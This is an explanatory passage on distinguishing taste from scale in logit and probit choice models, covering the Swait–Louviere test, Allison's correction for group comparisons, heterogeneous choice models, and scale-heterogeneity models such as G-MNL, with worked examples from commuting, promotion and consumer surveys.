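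In the invented example, the coefficients might look like this.

| Attribute | First group | Second group | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Clarity | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Politeness | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Length | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| Jargon | −0.70 | −0.43 | 0.61 |

The points lie near a line with a slope of about 0.65. If the second group disliked politeness, the point for politeness would fall below the horizontal axis, which a positive scale factor can't produce. A point well off the line, but with the same sign for both groups, would mean that the groups give that attribute a different relative weight.

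Unlike the test, which gives only one overall result, the plot shows which attribute causes a disagreement. But it is hard to allow for sampling error by eye. In *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, one person repeatedly picked the redder of two coloured boxes on a screen. The researchers then drew 10,000 random samples from 7,000 of these choices and treated each sample as a separate market or study. The estimated coefficient ranged from roughly 0.13 to 0.25, even though every choice came from the same person doing the same task. Fitting an ordinary regression line to the plotted points doesn't solve this, because it treats the first dataset's coefficients as exact and gives precise and imprecise estimates equal weight.

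### Australian commuters

Hensher and Louviere applied joint estimation to commuting in six Australian capital cities. Their survey asked people to choose between driving on a free road, driving on a toll road, taking a bus or busway, and taking a train or light rail. It varied travel times, fares, parking costs and other attributes across 81 sets of options. They had 2,016 survey choices and market data on 672 actual commutes. Busway and light rail were new options that appeared only in the survey, so market data alone gave no information about demand for them.

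They first estimated coefficients from the survey, then held four of them fixed and found the relative scale that best fitted the actual commutes. That scale was 0.475, so people's actual commuting choices responded about half as strongly to the recorded attributes as their survey answers did. The last column below multiplies each survey coefficient by 0.475 to show what the market coefficient should be if only scale differed.

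| Attribute | Survey | Market | Market ÷ survey | Survey × 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.548 | −0.470 | 0.86 | −0.260 |
| Time in the car | −0.061 | −0.008 | 0.12 | −0.029 |
| Time on public transport | −0.075 | −0.010 | 0.13 | −0.036 |
| Time to and from the stop | −0.029 | −0.059 | 2.01 | −0.014 |

The ratios range from 0.12 to 2.01, so the points would not lie near a single line. The three market coefficients for time are each about 2.5 to 3 standard errors from the value that 0.475 predicts, allowing for sampling error in both sets of coefficients. The trade-offs also differ. Dividing the public transport coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of an hour on the bus or train, which is about 8.20 Australian dollars in the survey and 1.20 in the market data. Scale cancels out in that division, so it can't explain the gap.

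The market coefficients for time may be poor estimates, since neither the car nor the public transport coefficient differs significantly from zero. That is the reason for borrowing from the survey, and if the survey weights are right, the joint model improves on the market data. But the two datasets disagree on the weights, so reading 0.475 as a measure of relative scale requires already trusting the survey weights.

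Scale affects forecasts. Hensher and Louviere report elasticities, which give the percentage change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its attributes rises by 1%. A 1% rise in the cost of driving alone reduces the probability of driving alone by 0.745% in the survey model and by 0.087% in the market model. The cost coefficients differ much less than the elasticities do, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as how common driving was in each dataset and what it cost.

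When they pooled the data and let every option have its own error variance, these figures fell to 0.474% for the survey options and 0.046% for the market options. They conclude that models with a constant error variance tend to overstate how readily commuters switch. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the extra scales were hard to estimate, and none of the nine was more than about 2.1 times its standard error.

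### Patients and caregivers in a 2026 simulation

Health researchers often want to know whether patients and the people who care for them value treatments differently. *Taste or Scale? (2026)* illustrates the Swait–Louviere test on this question with simulated data, so the right answer is known. In the simulation, 500 patients and 500 caregivers each make three choices between two hypothetical cancer treatments and no treatment. The treatments differ in months of life gained, survival rate, severity of side effects and cost, which can be 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 Canadian dollars. Both groups have the same weights but different scales.

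Someone who didn't know this could easily have wrongly concluded from the separate models that caregivers care less about side effects than patients do. The coefficient for side effects was significant at the 1% level for patients but only at the 10% level for caregivers. The patient model also fitted better, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.265 against 0.128.

The test gave the right answer at both stages. The statistic for common weights was 7.87, which the author reports as not significant at the 10% level, and the statistic for equal scale was 134.1. The first result was fairly close to the 10% threshold. Its p-value would be 0.096, just under 10%, with four degrees of freedom and 0.16 with five. The degrees of freedom depend on how many parameters the models contain. These were mixed logit models, which let some weights vary from person to person, and each measure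 of that variation adds a parameter.

The author also compared the groups' willingness to pay, from which scale cancels out, and found no significant differences. The author treats this as confirmation that the groups have the same preferences, but the estimates are too imprecise for that. Willingness to pay for ten percentage points of survival differed between the groups by $28,054, more than the highest treatment cost in the experiment, yet the p-value was 0.31. For an extra month of life, the difference was $8,047 with a p-value of 0.054, which was nearly a false positive.

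One simulated dataset shows that the test can give the right answer. Estimating how often it does requires many repetitions, as in the simulations by Helveston and colleagues.

### What happens when the weights differ

If the first stage rejects common weights, the relative scale no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose one group has coefficients of 1 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and the other has 1 and 0.5. If accuracy matters equally to both groups, their scales are equal and the second group cares half as much about politeness. If politeness matters equally to both, the second group's scale is 0.5 and it cares twice as much about accuracy. Both accounts fit the coefficients perfectly. A joint model with common weights would estimate a relative scale between 0.5 and 1, depending on which coefficient is estimated more precisely, and testing whether that number equals 1 would not be useful.

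The usual remedy, which Helveston and colleagues also recommend, is partial pooling, where each dataset gets its own weights for the attributes that fail the test and the other attributes keep common weights. If m of the K weights remain common, the joint model has m common weights, 2(K − m) separate ones and one relative scale, which is m − 1 fewer parameters than the separate models have. With m = 1, no restriction remains to test, and the relative scale is the ratio of the two coefficients that the analyst has assumed to reflect the same preference. Freeing weights until the test passes can therefore leave an estimate of relative scale that depends on very few attributes, which the analyst chose because they agree.

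Some parameters, such as alternative-specific constants, should be separate for each dataset from the start. An alternative-specific constant is a fixed amount added to the utility of an option, such as the train, to cover the average effect of everything unrecorded about it. In market data, it also reflects how many people take the train. In a survey, it depends on how the researcher chose and described the options. Hensher and Louviere gave each dataset its own constants, and in one of their joint models the constant for driving alone was −0.31 for survey choices and 0.66 for market choices. A difference in scale could not explain the change of sign. An analyst who insisted on common constants might reject pooling even if people traded time against money in the same way in both settings.

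### Sample size and shared errors

Failure to reject common weights doesn't show that the weights are equal. In the invented example, the first statistic was 6, below the critical value of 9.49. Twice as many choices with exactly the same pattern would double every log-likelihood and raise the statistic to 12, and the analyst would reject common weights. The two groups' coefficients would differ by the same amount as before, but the difference would be measured more precisely. Small studies will tend to pass the first stage, and very large ones may fail it because of differences too small to matter.

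Defenders of the test can answer that this is true of all significance tests, and that the analyst can also report how much the ratios of weights differ between the datasets. A narrow confidence interval around no difference supports pooling, but a wide one, like those implied by the willingness-to-pay results for patients and caregivers, does not settle whether to pool.

The test can also reject too often. Its chi-squared distribution assumes the errors are independent from one choice to the next, which is often untrue of market data. Thousands of people may choose from the same car models in the same year, and if one model has attractive styling that the analyst hasn't recorded, it affects all of their choices. Helveston and colleagues repeated their simulation with 1,000 market choices from a single set of 15 products, instead of a new set for each choice. The true weights were still the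 same in the survey and the market, but the test rejected common weights 81% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. The rejection rate approached 10% as the number of product sets rose to 1,000, but adding more buyers choosing from the same products would not fix the problem.

### Agreement between two wrong datasets

Helveston and colleagues also simulated cases in which the datasets agree because both are biased by similar amounts. Suppose attractive cars cost more and the analyst hasn't recorded attractiveness. Buyers will seem less bothered by price than they are, and the market data will overstate what they would pay for other attributes. If survey respondents also overstate what they would pay, by about the same amount, the datasets will agree. In this simulation the test rejected common weights only 12% of the time, although the estimates from both datasets and the pooled model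 were badly inflated.

In another simulation, market data overstated willingness to pay and survey data understated it. The test rejected common weights every time, yet the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either separate estimate. So the test can detect disagreement between datasets, but it can't show whether pooling will bring the estimates closer to people's real preferences. The analyst has to judge that from how the data arose. Helveston and colleagues found that only one of 29 studies that pooled survey and market data considered bias from unrecorded attributes in the market data.

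When datasets give different weights, the pooled weights are closer to those from the more informative dataset, which isn't always the larger one. A survey with varied options can provide more information than a much larger set of purchases from the same few products. Helveston and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the information about each weight comes from each source. In the simulation with opposite errors, the survey's share of the information rose from 41% to 81% as they increased the survey from 750 choices to 3,000, and the pooled estimate moved towards the survey estimate.

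### Disagreement within a group

Differences between people in the same dataset can look like a lower scale. Suppose the people in two groups all choose equally consistently. Everyone in the first group has log-odds of 1 in favour of answer A. In the second, half have log-odds of 3 and half have log-odds of −1, so the average is still 1. But the second group picks A about 61% of the time overall, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45. A logit model with one set of weights would therefore estimate the second group's scale as 0.45 relative to the first, even though the groups differ only in how much their members agree.

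If people disagree to a similar extent about every attribute, all the coefficients shrink by roughly the same factor. The datasets can then pass the first stage and fail the second, just as they would if one group were noisier. If people disagree about only one attribute, its coefficient shrinks more than the others, and the first stage may reject common weights even though the groups have the same average preferences.

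Analysts can respond by fitting mixed logit models to each dataset before running the test, as *Taste or Scale?* does. This needs several choices from each person to work well, and Davis and colleagues repeat Hess and Rose's warning that even models that let both scale and preferences vary may not separate the two. Where the data include repeated questions, flip rates offer a more direct check. In the example above, the divided group would have an average flip rate of 24%, against 39% for the first group. If careless answers had caused the divided group's low scale instead, its flip rate would be above 39%.

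## Comparing logit and probit coefficients across groups

Sociologists often fit the same logit or probit model to two groups, such as men and women, to find out whether something matters more in one group. Each group's coefficients include that group's scale, so unequal error variance can make them differ even when the effects are the same. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) drew sociologists' attention to this problem and proposed a correction. Other researchers have since criticised the correction, and some doubt that most studies need one. Much of the argument has been about Allison's own example, the promotion of biochemists.

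### Articles and promotion

Allison had data on 301 male and 177 female scientists who received their doctorates in the late 1950s and early 1960s and later became assistant professors in American graduate departments. Each year as an assistant professor counted as one observation, and the outcome was whether the scientist was promoted to associate professor that year. He fitted one logit model to the 1,741 observations on men and another to the 1,056 on women.

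| Attribute | Men | Women | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as assistant professor | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.26 |
| Published articles | 0.0737 | 0.0340 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 |

An additional article raised the odds of promotion by 7.6% for men and 3.5% for women, and the difference between the two coefficients was significant at the 5% level. Universities appeared to reward men about twice as much as women for publishing.

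Allison's alternative explanation assumes that each scientist has an unobserved propensity for promotion, a weighted sum of the recorded attributes plus an error. Universities promote scientists whose propensity exceeds a threshold. The error covers everything else that affects promotion, and it may have mattered more for women, because there is evidence that their careers in this period were more varied than men's. Women's scale μ would then be lower, and all their coefficients would be closer to zero, even if an article added as much to a woman's propensity as to a man's.

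All five of the women's coefficients are closer to zero. Unequal error variance alone would explain the gap for articles only if the standard deviation of women's errors were about 2.2 times that of men's. But a difference in scale shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, and the ratios in the table range from 0.26 to 0.86. Unequal error variance can account for the whole pattern only if sampling error produced that spread.

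### Allison's correction

Allison's model adds one parameter, δ, for the difference in scale:

log-odds of promotion = (1 + δG) × (a + bG + w·x)

Here G is 1 for women and 0 for men, x stands for the recorded attributes and w for their effects on the propensity. The term b allows for a difference between men and women that the attributes don't explain. Allison sets the men's scale to 1 by convention, so 1 + δ is the women's scale relative to the men's.

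The data can't determine δ if every effect may differ between the groups, so Allison has to assume that at least one attribute has the same true effect in both. Dividing the women's coefficient for that attribute by the men's then gives 1 + δ.

Allison began by assuming that each of the five effects was the same for men and women. The estimate of δ was −0.26, which makes the women's scale 0.74 times the men's and the standard deviation of their errors about 35% larger. Under this model, the coefficient for articles is 0.064 for men and 0.047 for women. All ten implied coefficients are within about 1.1 standard errors of the separate estimates. Comparing this model's fit with that of the separate models is the first stage of the Swait–Louviere test, modified to give each group its own intercept. The statistic was 7.10 on four degrees of freedom (p = 0.13), so Allison didn't reject equal effects.

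Allison then let the effect of articles differ between men and women and kept the other four effects equal. The estimated effect was 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, and the difference was no longer significant. He concluded that unequal error variance could easily explain the original result. However, Williams points out that the correction reduced the difference between the coefficients by only 23%. The estimated effect for women is still little more than half the effect for men, so these estimates are weak evidence of equal treatment.

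The result also depends on which effects the analyst assumes are equal for men and women. If only the effect of department prestige is equal, the relative scale is 0.86, and an article raises a woman's propensity for promotion 54% as much as a man's. If only the effect of college selectivity is equal, the relative scale is 0.26, and an article raises a woman's propensity 1.8 times as much as a man's. The second pair of estimates depends on a very imprecise coefficient, but we can't tell from the promotion data alone which assumption is right.

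Allison acknowledged that if every true effect were 40% lower for women, his test would be unlikely to detect the difference, however large the sample. He also warned against drawing substantive conclusions from the example, because the original study of these scientists recorded many more attributes. In that study's larger models, men's coefficients weren't systematically bigger than women's. Adding any attribute that affects promotion reduces the error variance, which leaves less room for that variance to differ between groups.

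### How often naive comparisons mislead

Hoetker (2004), in *Confounded Coefficients*, used simulations to find out how much harm unequal error variance does in practice. He created two groups that differed only in the size of their errors, so two attributes had the same effects in both groups. For each ratio of error sizes, he generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations and tested at the 5% level whether the coefficient for one attribute differed between the groups. He also applied Allison's test of whether any effect differed.

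| Ratio of error standard deviations | False differences, naive comparison | False differences, Allison's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55 | 53 |
| 1.2 | 223 | 54 |
| 1.4 | 681 | 46 |
| 1.6 | 923 | 42 |
| 1.8 | 988 | 45 |

The naive comparison of coefficients would report a false difference between the groups about 50 times in 1,000 by chance. When one group's errors were 40% larger, it did so 681 times. The 681 figure depends on how precisely a study estimates its coefficients, so a larger study would report a false difference more often.

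Unequal noise can also hide a real difference or make it appear reversed. In another of Hoetker's simulations, an attribute had a 25% larger effect in the group with errors three times as large. He fitted a single model to both groups, with an interaction term for the difference in effect. The term was statistically significant with the correct sign in 4 of 1,000 datasets and with the wrong sign in 94.

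Allison's test did much better. With errors 40% larger in one group, it detected a 20% difference in one attribute's effect in 619 of 1,000 datasets and a 50% difference in 998. These simulations suited the method, though, because the other attribute had the same effect in both groups.

Hoetker also tested comparing the ratio of two coefficients across groups, which needs no such assumption. In datasets of 1,000 observations, this approach wrongly reported a difference 41 times in 1,000, about as often as it should. In datasets of 100 observations, it did so 331 times in 1,000. These figures show that false alarms are a serious problem in small samples, although Hoetker focuses mainly on the risk of missing real differences.

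### When real differences pass for noise

Williams tested Allison's procedure under the opposite conditions, with equal error variance and unequal effects. Both attributes had an effect of 1 in the first group. In the second group, one attribute's effect was always 2, and Williams varied the other's. Each simulated dataset had 500 people per group.

| Second attribute's effect in second group | Wrongly found unequal error variance | Correctly found unequal effects | Estimated difference for first attribute (true value 1) |
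|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 99.9% | 3.35 |
| 1.0 | 92.3% | 90.7% | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 98.4% | 35.5% | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 5.1% | 0.01 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 59.8% | −0.33 |

The procedure nearly always reported a difference in error variance that didn't exist. Its test for unequal variance assumes that effects are equal across groups, so it attributes any difference in effects to variance. The estimate in the last column is accurate only when the second attribute's effect is 1 in both groups, which fits that assumption. When that effect is 2 in the second group, all of the group's effects are double those in the first. Allison had conceded that the procedure fails in this case, but the row for 1.5 shows that it also misses most real differences when the effects are only roughly proportional.

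The order of the tests also affects the conclusion. Allison first allowed for unequal scale and then found no significant difference in the effect of articles. Williams notes that an analyst who tests the effect of articles first finds a significant difference in it, and then no significant difference in scale. Log-likelihoods from Allison and from Williams (2024), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, show that the two explanations fit about equally well.

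| Model | Extra parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effects, equal scale | 0 | −838.53 |
| Women's scale free | 1 | −836.28 |
| Women's article effect free | 1 | −835.75 |
| Both free | 2 | −835.13 |
| Women's article effect free, plus articles squared | 2 | −823.31 |

Letting the effect of articles for women differ from men's improves the fit slightly more than letting the scale differ, but the difference is far too small to choose between them. Once the model includes either one, adding the other doesn't significantly improve the fit.

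For the last row, Williams added the square of the number of articles, which allows the reward for publishing to taper off. The gap between the men's and women's article coefficients then shrank from 0.0375 (p = 0.017) to 0.0045 (p = 0.81), and the fit improved much more than with any other change in the table. In the new model, an additional article raises the log-odds of promotion by about 0.15 for someone with no articles and by about 0.05 for someone with 20. The women's article counts were more spread out than the men's, which may be why a straight line fitted to their data was flatter. If so, the original contrast had little to do with unequal rewards or unequal noise.

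### Heterogeneous choice models

Williams recommends a broader family of models, called heterogeneous choice or location-scale models, of which Allison's is a special case. They have one equation for the choice and another for the error variance:

P(yes) = σ(w·x / e^(γ·z))

The attributes x affect the choice, and the variables z affect the size of the errors through the scale μ = e^(−γ·z). If z contains only gender, this is Allison's model in different notation. For the biochemists, γ is 0.302, so the standard deviation of the errors is e^0.302 = 1.35 times as large for women as for men.

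The variance equation can include several variables, including ones that aren't group labels. When Williams used a stepwise procedure to select them for the biochemists, it selected the number of articles but not gender. He finds this plausible because scientists with few articles mostly don't get tenure, while careers vary more among those with many.

These models also work with graded answers, which contain more information about scale. A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of one threshold a person is on. Four grades of agreement have three thresholds, and the distances between them provide a unit of measurement. If both groups use the same thresholds, the analyst can estimate their relative scale without assuming that any attribute has the same effect in both. The assumption of shared thresholds can also fail. Williams cites research on health surveys in which equally healthy people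 of different ages, sexes or education levels place the thresholds differently.

Williams illustrates the method with American survey data from 1977 and 1989 on whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her child as a mother who doesn't work. In an ordinary model for graded answers, which assumes equal error variance throughout, strong disagreement fell by an estimated 5.0 percentage points between the surveys and strong agreement rose by 7.4. When he let the error variance depend on year and sex, the estimated fall was 7.9 points and the estimated rise only a little over 4. Opinions had become less spread out, and part of this change appeared in the ordinary model as a move towards strong support.

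In simulations by Keele and Park, reported by Williams, omitting a relevant variable from the variance equation biased the estimates more than ignoring unequal variance altogether. Even with the right variables, models of yes-or-no outcomes gave standard errors that were too small. When Keele and Park recalculated the standard errors for an earlier study of attitudes to abortion, 13 of its 22 significant coefficients remained significant.

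### One equation, two readings

Even a correctly specified model leaves open whether a proportional change in all the coefficients comes from the effects themselves or from error variance. The sociologists Hauser and Andrew developed a model to study why family background has less influence on later educational transitions, such as entering college, than on earlier ones. They assumed that all the effects of background shrink by a common factor from one transition to the next. They interpreted this as a real change in the effects rather than a result of error variance.

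Williams applied their program to the biochemists. The common factor for women was 0.74, and subtracting 1 from the unrounded value gave −0.2608, the same as Allison's δ. The log-likelihood and the coefficients for all five attributes also matched, because the two models are the same equation. In the terms used for raters, Allison's model attributes the factor of 0.74 to μ, while the other model attributes it to w.

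A reader who follows Hauser and Andrew would conclude that universities gave women about a quarter less credit for every qualification, while one who follows Allison would conclude that qualifications counted equally and that women's careers depended more on factors nobody recorded. Williams (2013), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients across groups*, explains that the two readings also call for different remedies. If universities undervalue women's articles, they should examine how they evaluate research, but if family obligations make women's careers less predictable, universities should consider making the workplace more family-friendly.

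### Comparing predicted probabilities

Long (2009), in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities*, compares probabilities instead of coefficients. He fits a model in which every coefficient can differ by sex, then calculates the chance of promotion for men and women with the same record. Each probability depends only on the product of scale and effects, which the data identify, so he does not have to assume that any effects are equal for men and women.

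In a model with the number of articles as the only attribute, a man with 15 articles had a 23% chance of promotion in a given year and a woman had 14%, a significant difference. For people with 7 articles, about the average, the difference was 1.6 percentage points and not significant. At 40 articles it was about 45 points, although few scientists published that much. Long therefore plots the difference over the whole range of articles instead of looking for one answer to whether articles matter more for men. When the model has more attributes, he repeats the plot for different values of them. He warns against relying on combinations of attributes that few people in the data have, such as women with many publications in the most prestigious departments.

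A related measure, the marginal effect, is the change in probability when one attribute changes slightly. In a logit model it equals the coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so a given coefficient moves the probability most when p is near 50%. Long points out that two groups with identical coefficients can have quite different marginal effects if one group starts with a lower chance of promotion.

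Predicted probabilities show whether men and women with the same record had the same chance of promotion, but not why their chances differed. For example, suppose a man and a woman are in their seventh year, each with 15 articles, a degree from a college of average selectivity and a job in a department of average prestige. Allison's separate models for men and women give the man a 43% chance of promotion and the woman 30%. His model in which qualifications have the same effects for both but the scale differs gives 43% and 29%, nearly the same gap. Long acknowledges that comparing probabilities can't separate differences in effects from differences in error variance. Williams replies that a policymaker would learn that something may need correcting, but not where to start.

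### The case that there is no problem

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept Allison's mathematics but argue that most researchers needn't worry about it. They ask readers to imagine two flawless randomised experiments with the same treatment, which raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in group A and from 50% to 80% in group B. The odds of success rise sixfold in A and fourfold in B, so on this measure the treatment has a larger effect in A. Kuha and Mills find it absurd that even this conclusion would be unsafe if comparing logit coefficients across groups were invalid in general.

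The conclusion is safe, they argue, because it concerns success itself, which has the same meaning in both groups. The comparison becomes a problem only when someone reads the coefficients as effects on a hidden continuous variable. A larger error variance in B could then mean that the treatment had a bigger effect on the hidden variable in B than in A. But for many outcomes, such as death, marriage and unemployment, the outcome itself is of interest, and the "propensity" behind it may be only a convenient step in deriving the formula.

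To see what researchers are interested in, Kuha and Mills examined 100 articles that cite Mood's paper on logistic regression. Of these, 84 analysed a yes-or-no outcome, and none explicitly distinguished that outcome from a hidden variable. In 17% of the 84, a hidden variable such as academic ability, trust or pain could have been of interest. In nearly all of those cases, the researchers had measured it on a graded or continuous scale and created the problem themselves by collapsing it to yes or no.

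Kuha and Mills add that a logit coefficient can mislead anyone who does care about a hidden variable even in a single experiment, with no groups to compare. Suppose a course raises students' average ability from 1 unit above the pass mark to 1.3 units, but also makes their ability more varied, so that the standard deviation of the errors grows by half. The pass rate falls from 73.1% to 70.4%, because the log-odds drop from 1 to 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. The logit coefficient for the course would be negative, which correctly reflects the fall in passes, but a reader who took it as an effect on ability would get the direction wrong.

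Kuha and Mills also answer the worry that coefficients change when a model includes more attributes, even ones unrelated to the attribute of interest. In their invented example, a treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 66.7% among men and from 20% to 33.3% among women, so the odds double for each sex. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the rate rises from 35% to 50%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.86. Both factors are correct, because 2 applies within each sex and 1.86 applies to the whole population. The same reasoning would explain why Mood's coefficient for intelligence rose when she added sex to the model, since it then compared students of the same sex instead of describing the whole population.

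On this view, an effect is always specific to a group of people, and differences between groups are one reason effects differ. If unrecorded obstacles meant that publishing did less for women's chances of promotion, then the effect of publishing really was smaller for women. Williams's point about remedies still applies, since a university that wants to close the gap needs to know its cause. But Kuha and Mills can reply that an arbitrary assumption about equal effects won't reveal the cause. They describe Allison's method as moving the assumptions from one part of the model to another, and models that fit equally well can give very different estimates.

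### When the hidden quantity is the target

Kuha and Mills's argument has an exception that covers preference strength. They list models of economic choice, along with studies of an animal's tolerance to a poison and a person's genetic liability to a disease, as cases where the hidden variable may be what researchers want to study. In a choice between two products, the hidden variable is the gap in utility between them.

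Kuha and Mills are right that it is valid to compare how often each group picks the more accurate of two answers if the aim is only to predict their choices. But whether accuracy matters less to one group is a question about utility, and predicted probabilities don't help answer it because they depend on the same product of scale and gap.

For cases like this, Kuha and Mills recommend measuring the hidden variable better. Researchers would collect several indicators of it, as examiners do when they estimate ability from many test questions. For each yes-or-no indicator j, the model is

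P(yes on j) = σ(τ_j + λ_j × hidden variable)

where τ_j reflects how easily people say yes and λ_j reflects how sharply their answers respond to the hidden variable. At least three indicators are necessary within one group. To compare two groups, the analyst must also assume that at least two of the indicators have the same τ and λ in both.

That assumption may be reasonable for a well-designed exam, but it is hard to defend when the indicators are further choices by the same raters. A careless group's answers would depend less strongly on preference on every question, so all of its λ values would be lower. Assuming equal λ values means assuming that the groups are equally consistent, and the model would then estimate the careless group's preferences as weaker. Some of the additional indicators must therefore have a link to preference that doesn't depend on how carefully people choose. Graded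 answers could help if both groups used the same thresholds, though careless raters might not.

Kuha and Mills quote the statistician Joseph Berkson, who objected in 1951 to colleagues who wrote about animals' hidden tolerances as though they had measured them. Berkson would accept such a quantity if its proponents could say what it was, so that independent experiments could check it. By that standard, a claim that one group of raters has stronger preferences than another needs evidence beyond the choices used to estimate those preferences.

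## Separating scale from taste when both vary between people

An analyst who compares men with women, or survey answers with purchases, knows the groups in advance. But people within a group also differ in what they value (taste) and in how consistently they choose (scale). From 1999 onwards, the choice modeller Jordan Louviere and colleagues argued that much of what researchers had read as variation in taste was really variation in scale. Their argument led to new models meant to measure the two separately, and then to a dispute over whether any model can do so.

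### The claim that people differ mainly in scale

Louviere's best evidence came from surveys that asked each person enough questions to fit a separate model to that person's choices, which avoids assuming how preferences are distributed in the population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007 working paper, published in *Marketing Science* in 2010) summarises what he and his colleagues concluded from these models. The estimated coefficients weren't normally distributed across people, and one person's coefficients often looked roughly like a multiple of another's.

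Suppose three raters have coefficients of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 for accuracy and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for politeness. All three trade accuracy against politeness at the same rate of three to one, so they differ only in scale, a single number per person that multiplies both coefficients. An analyst who looked at accuracy alone would mistake this for large differences in taste. With ten attributes, describing how normally distributed weights vary and correlate takes 55 numbers, whereas describing how scale varies can take just one.

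The claim that people differ only in scale is also easy to test, because it implies that they agree on which attributes are good or bad and on how to trade them off.

### Three models of how people differ

Write θ_n for person n's coefficients, which equal the scale μ_n times the weights w_n. The models differ in what they assume about θ_n.

Mixed logit gives each person their own θ_n, drawn from a distribution f(θ) whose parameters the analyst estimates. The probability of a person's T choices is

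P(choices 1 to T) = ∫ P_1(θ) × … × P_T(θ) × f(θ) dθ

Each P_t(θ) is the ordinary logit probability of the option the person chose on occasion t. The integral averages the product over all possible coefficient values, giving more weight to common ones. In practice, the model needs several choices per person, because one choice gives almost no information about how a person differs from others. Buckell, Wreford and colleagues (2025) describe mixed logit as by far the most common choice model in health research in *A Break from the Norm?*. Analysts usually assume normal distributions, and many also assume that the coefficients are uncorrelated, which means that someone who cares a lot about accuracy is no more likely than anyone else to care a lot about politeness.

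The scaled multinomial logit model, or S-MNL, gives everyone the same weights and lets only scale vary:

θ_n = μ_n × w, where μ_n = exp(−τ²/2 + τz_n)

Here z_n is a standard normal draw for each person, so μ_n is always positive and averages 1. The parameter τ sets how much scale varies. If τ is zero, the model reduces to ordinary logit.

The generalised multinomial logit model, or G-MNL, combines the two:

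θ_n = μ_n × w + γη_n + (1 − γ)μ_n × η_n

The vector η_n is normally distributed and contains person n's departures from the average weights w. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the formula becomes θ_n = μ_n(w + η_n), so scale multiplies all of a person's weights. At γ = 1, scale multiplies only the average weights. Setting τ to zero gives mixed logit, and removing η_n gives S-MNL.

### Ten datasets

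Fiebig, Louviere and two colleagues fitted these models to ten choice experiments. They compared models with different numbers of parameters mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises each extra parameter. The table shows how much the models improved the log-likelihood over ordinary logit.

| Experiment | People | Gain from scale alone | Gain from G-MNL | Scale alone ÷ G-MNL | Best model by BIC |
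|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests, Jewish sample | 210 | 494 | 1,237 | 40% | G-MNL |
| Genetic tests, general sample | 261 | 1,082 | 1,735 | 62% | G-MNL |
| Mobile phones | 493 | 373 | 526 | 71% | S-MNL, varying constants |
| Pizza A | 178 | 76 | 333 | 23% | G-MNL |
| Holidays A | 331 | 99 | 597 | 17% | G-MNL |
| Pap smears | 79 | 404 | 614 | 66% | G-MNL |
| Pizza B | 328 | 140 | 1,079 | 13% | G-MNL |
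| Holidays B | 683 | 451 | 2,032 | 22% | G-MNL |
| Charge cards A | 827 | 137 | 620 | 22% | S-MNL, varying constants |
| Charge cards B | 827 | 153 | 736 | 21% | S-MNL, varying constants |

A model with a random scale factor ranked first in all ten datasets, which Fiebig and colleagues call striking evidence of the importance of scale heterogeneity. In the Jewish sample, the estimate of τ, which measures how much scale varies between people, was 0.45. At that value, a person at the 90th percentile of scale would have coefficients 57% above average, and a person at the 10th percentile would have coefficients 46% below average.

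The claim that people differ only in scale has much weaker support. In the three experiments where a version of S-MNL performed best, that version also let the alternative-specific constants differ between people, which is a difference in taste. When only scale varied, S-MNL had a worse BIC than mixed logit in every experiment. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) likewise found that varying scale alone improved on ordinary logit but fitted worse than models with differences in taste.

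To check whether BIC can detect differences in scale, Fiebig and colleagues simulated 40 datasets in which people had normally distributed weights and the same scale. BIC wrongly selected a model with a random scale in five of them. The Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, did so in 19. The simulations don't show which model BIC would select if everyone had the same scale but the weights followed some other distribution.

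The second pizza experiment shows which choices G-MNL fitted better. Each person made 32 choices between two delivery services. Of the 328 people, 24 always picked the one with fresh ingredients when the two differed on this, and 27 always picked the cheaper one. Others seemed to respond to hardly anything. Fiebig and colleagues used both models to predict what would happen if one of two identical services switched to fresh ingredients and charged four dollars more. G-MNL predicted that about 8% of people would be almost certain to choose that service and 5% almost certain to refuse it. Mixed logit put almost nobody at either extreme, but the two models predicted similar market shares for the service, 51% and 52%.

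People who always choose fresh ingredients and people who always choose the lower price can't have the same relative weights. A high scale makes a person's choices more predictable, but it doesn't explain why one person always chooses freshness and another the lower price. Their choices are therefore evidence that extreme coefficients are more common than a normal distribution implies, not that people differ mainly in scale.

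### Hess and Rose's objection

Hess and Rose accept that some people probably do choose more consistently than others. They deny that a random scale factor can measure this. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's choices depend only on θ_n = μ_n × w_n, so they can't reveal μ_n and w_n separately.
2. If μ_n and w_n vary randomly between people, so does their product. Any assumption about how μ_n and w_n vary is therefore an assumption about the distribution of θ_n.
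3. Mixed logit estimates the distribution of θ_n directly. If all the coefficients can vary and be correlated, it already allows for differences in scale, which make all of a person's coefficients large or small together.
4. If adding a random scale leaves the possible distributions of θ_n unchanged, the two models are the same model in different notation. If it adds new ones, a better fit may mean only that one of these describes θ_n better.

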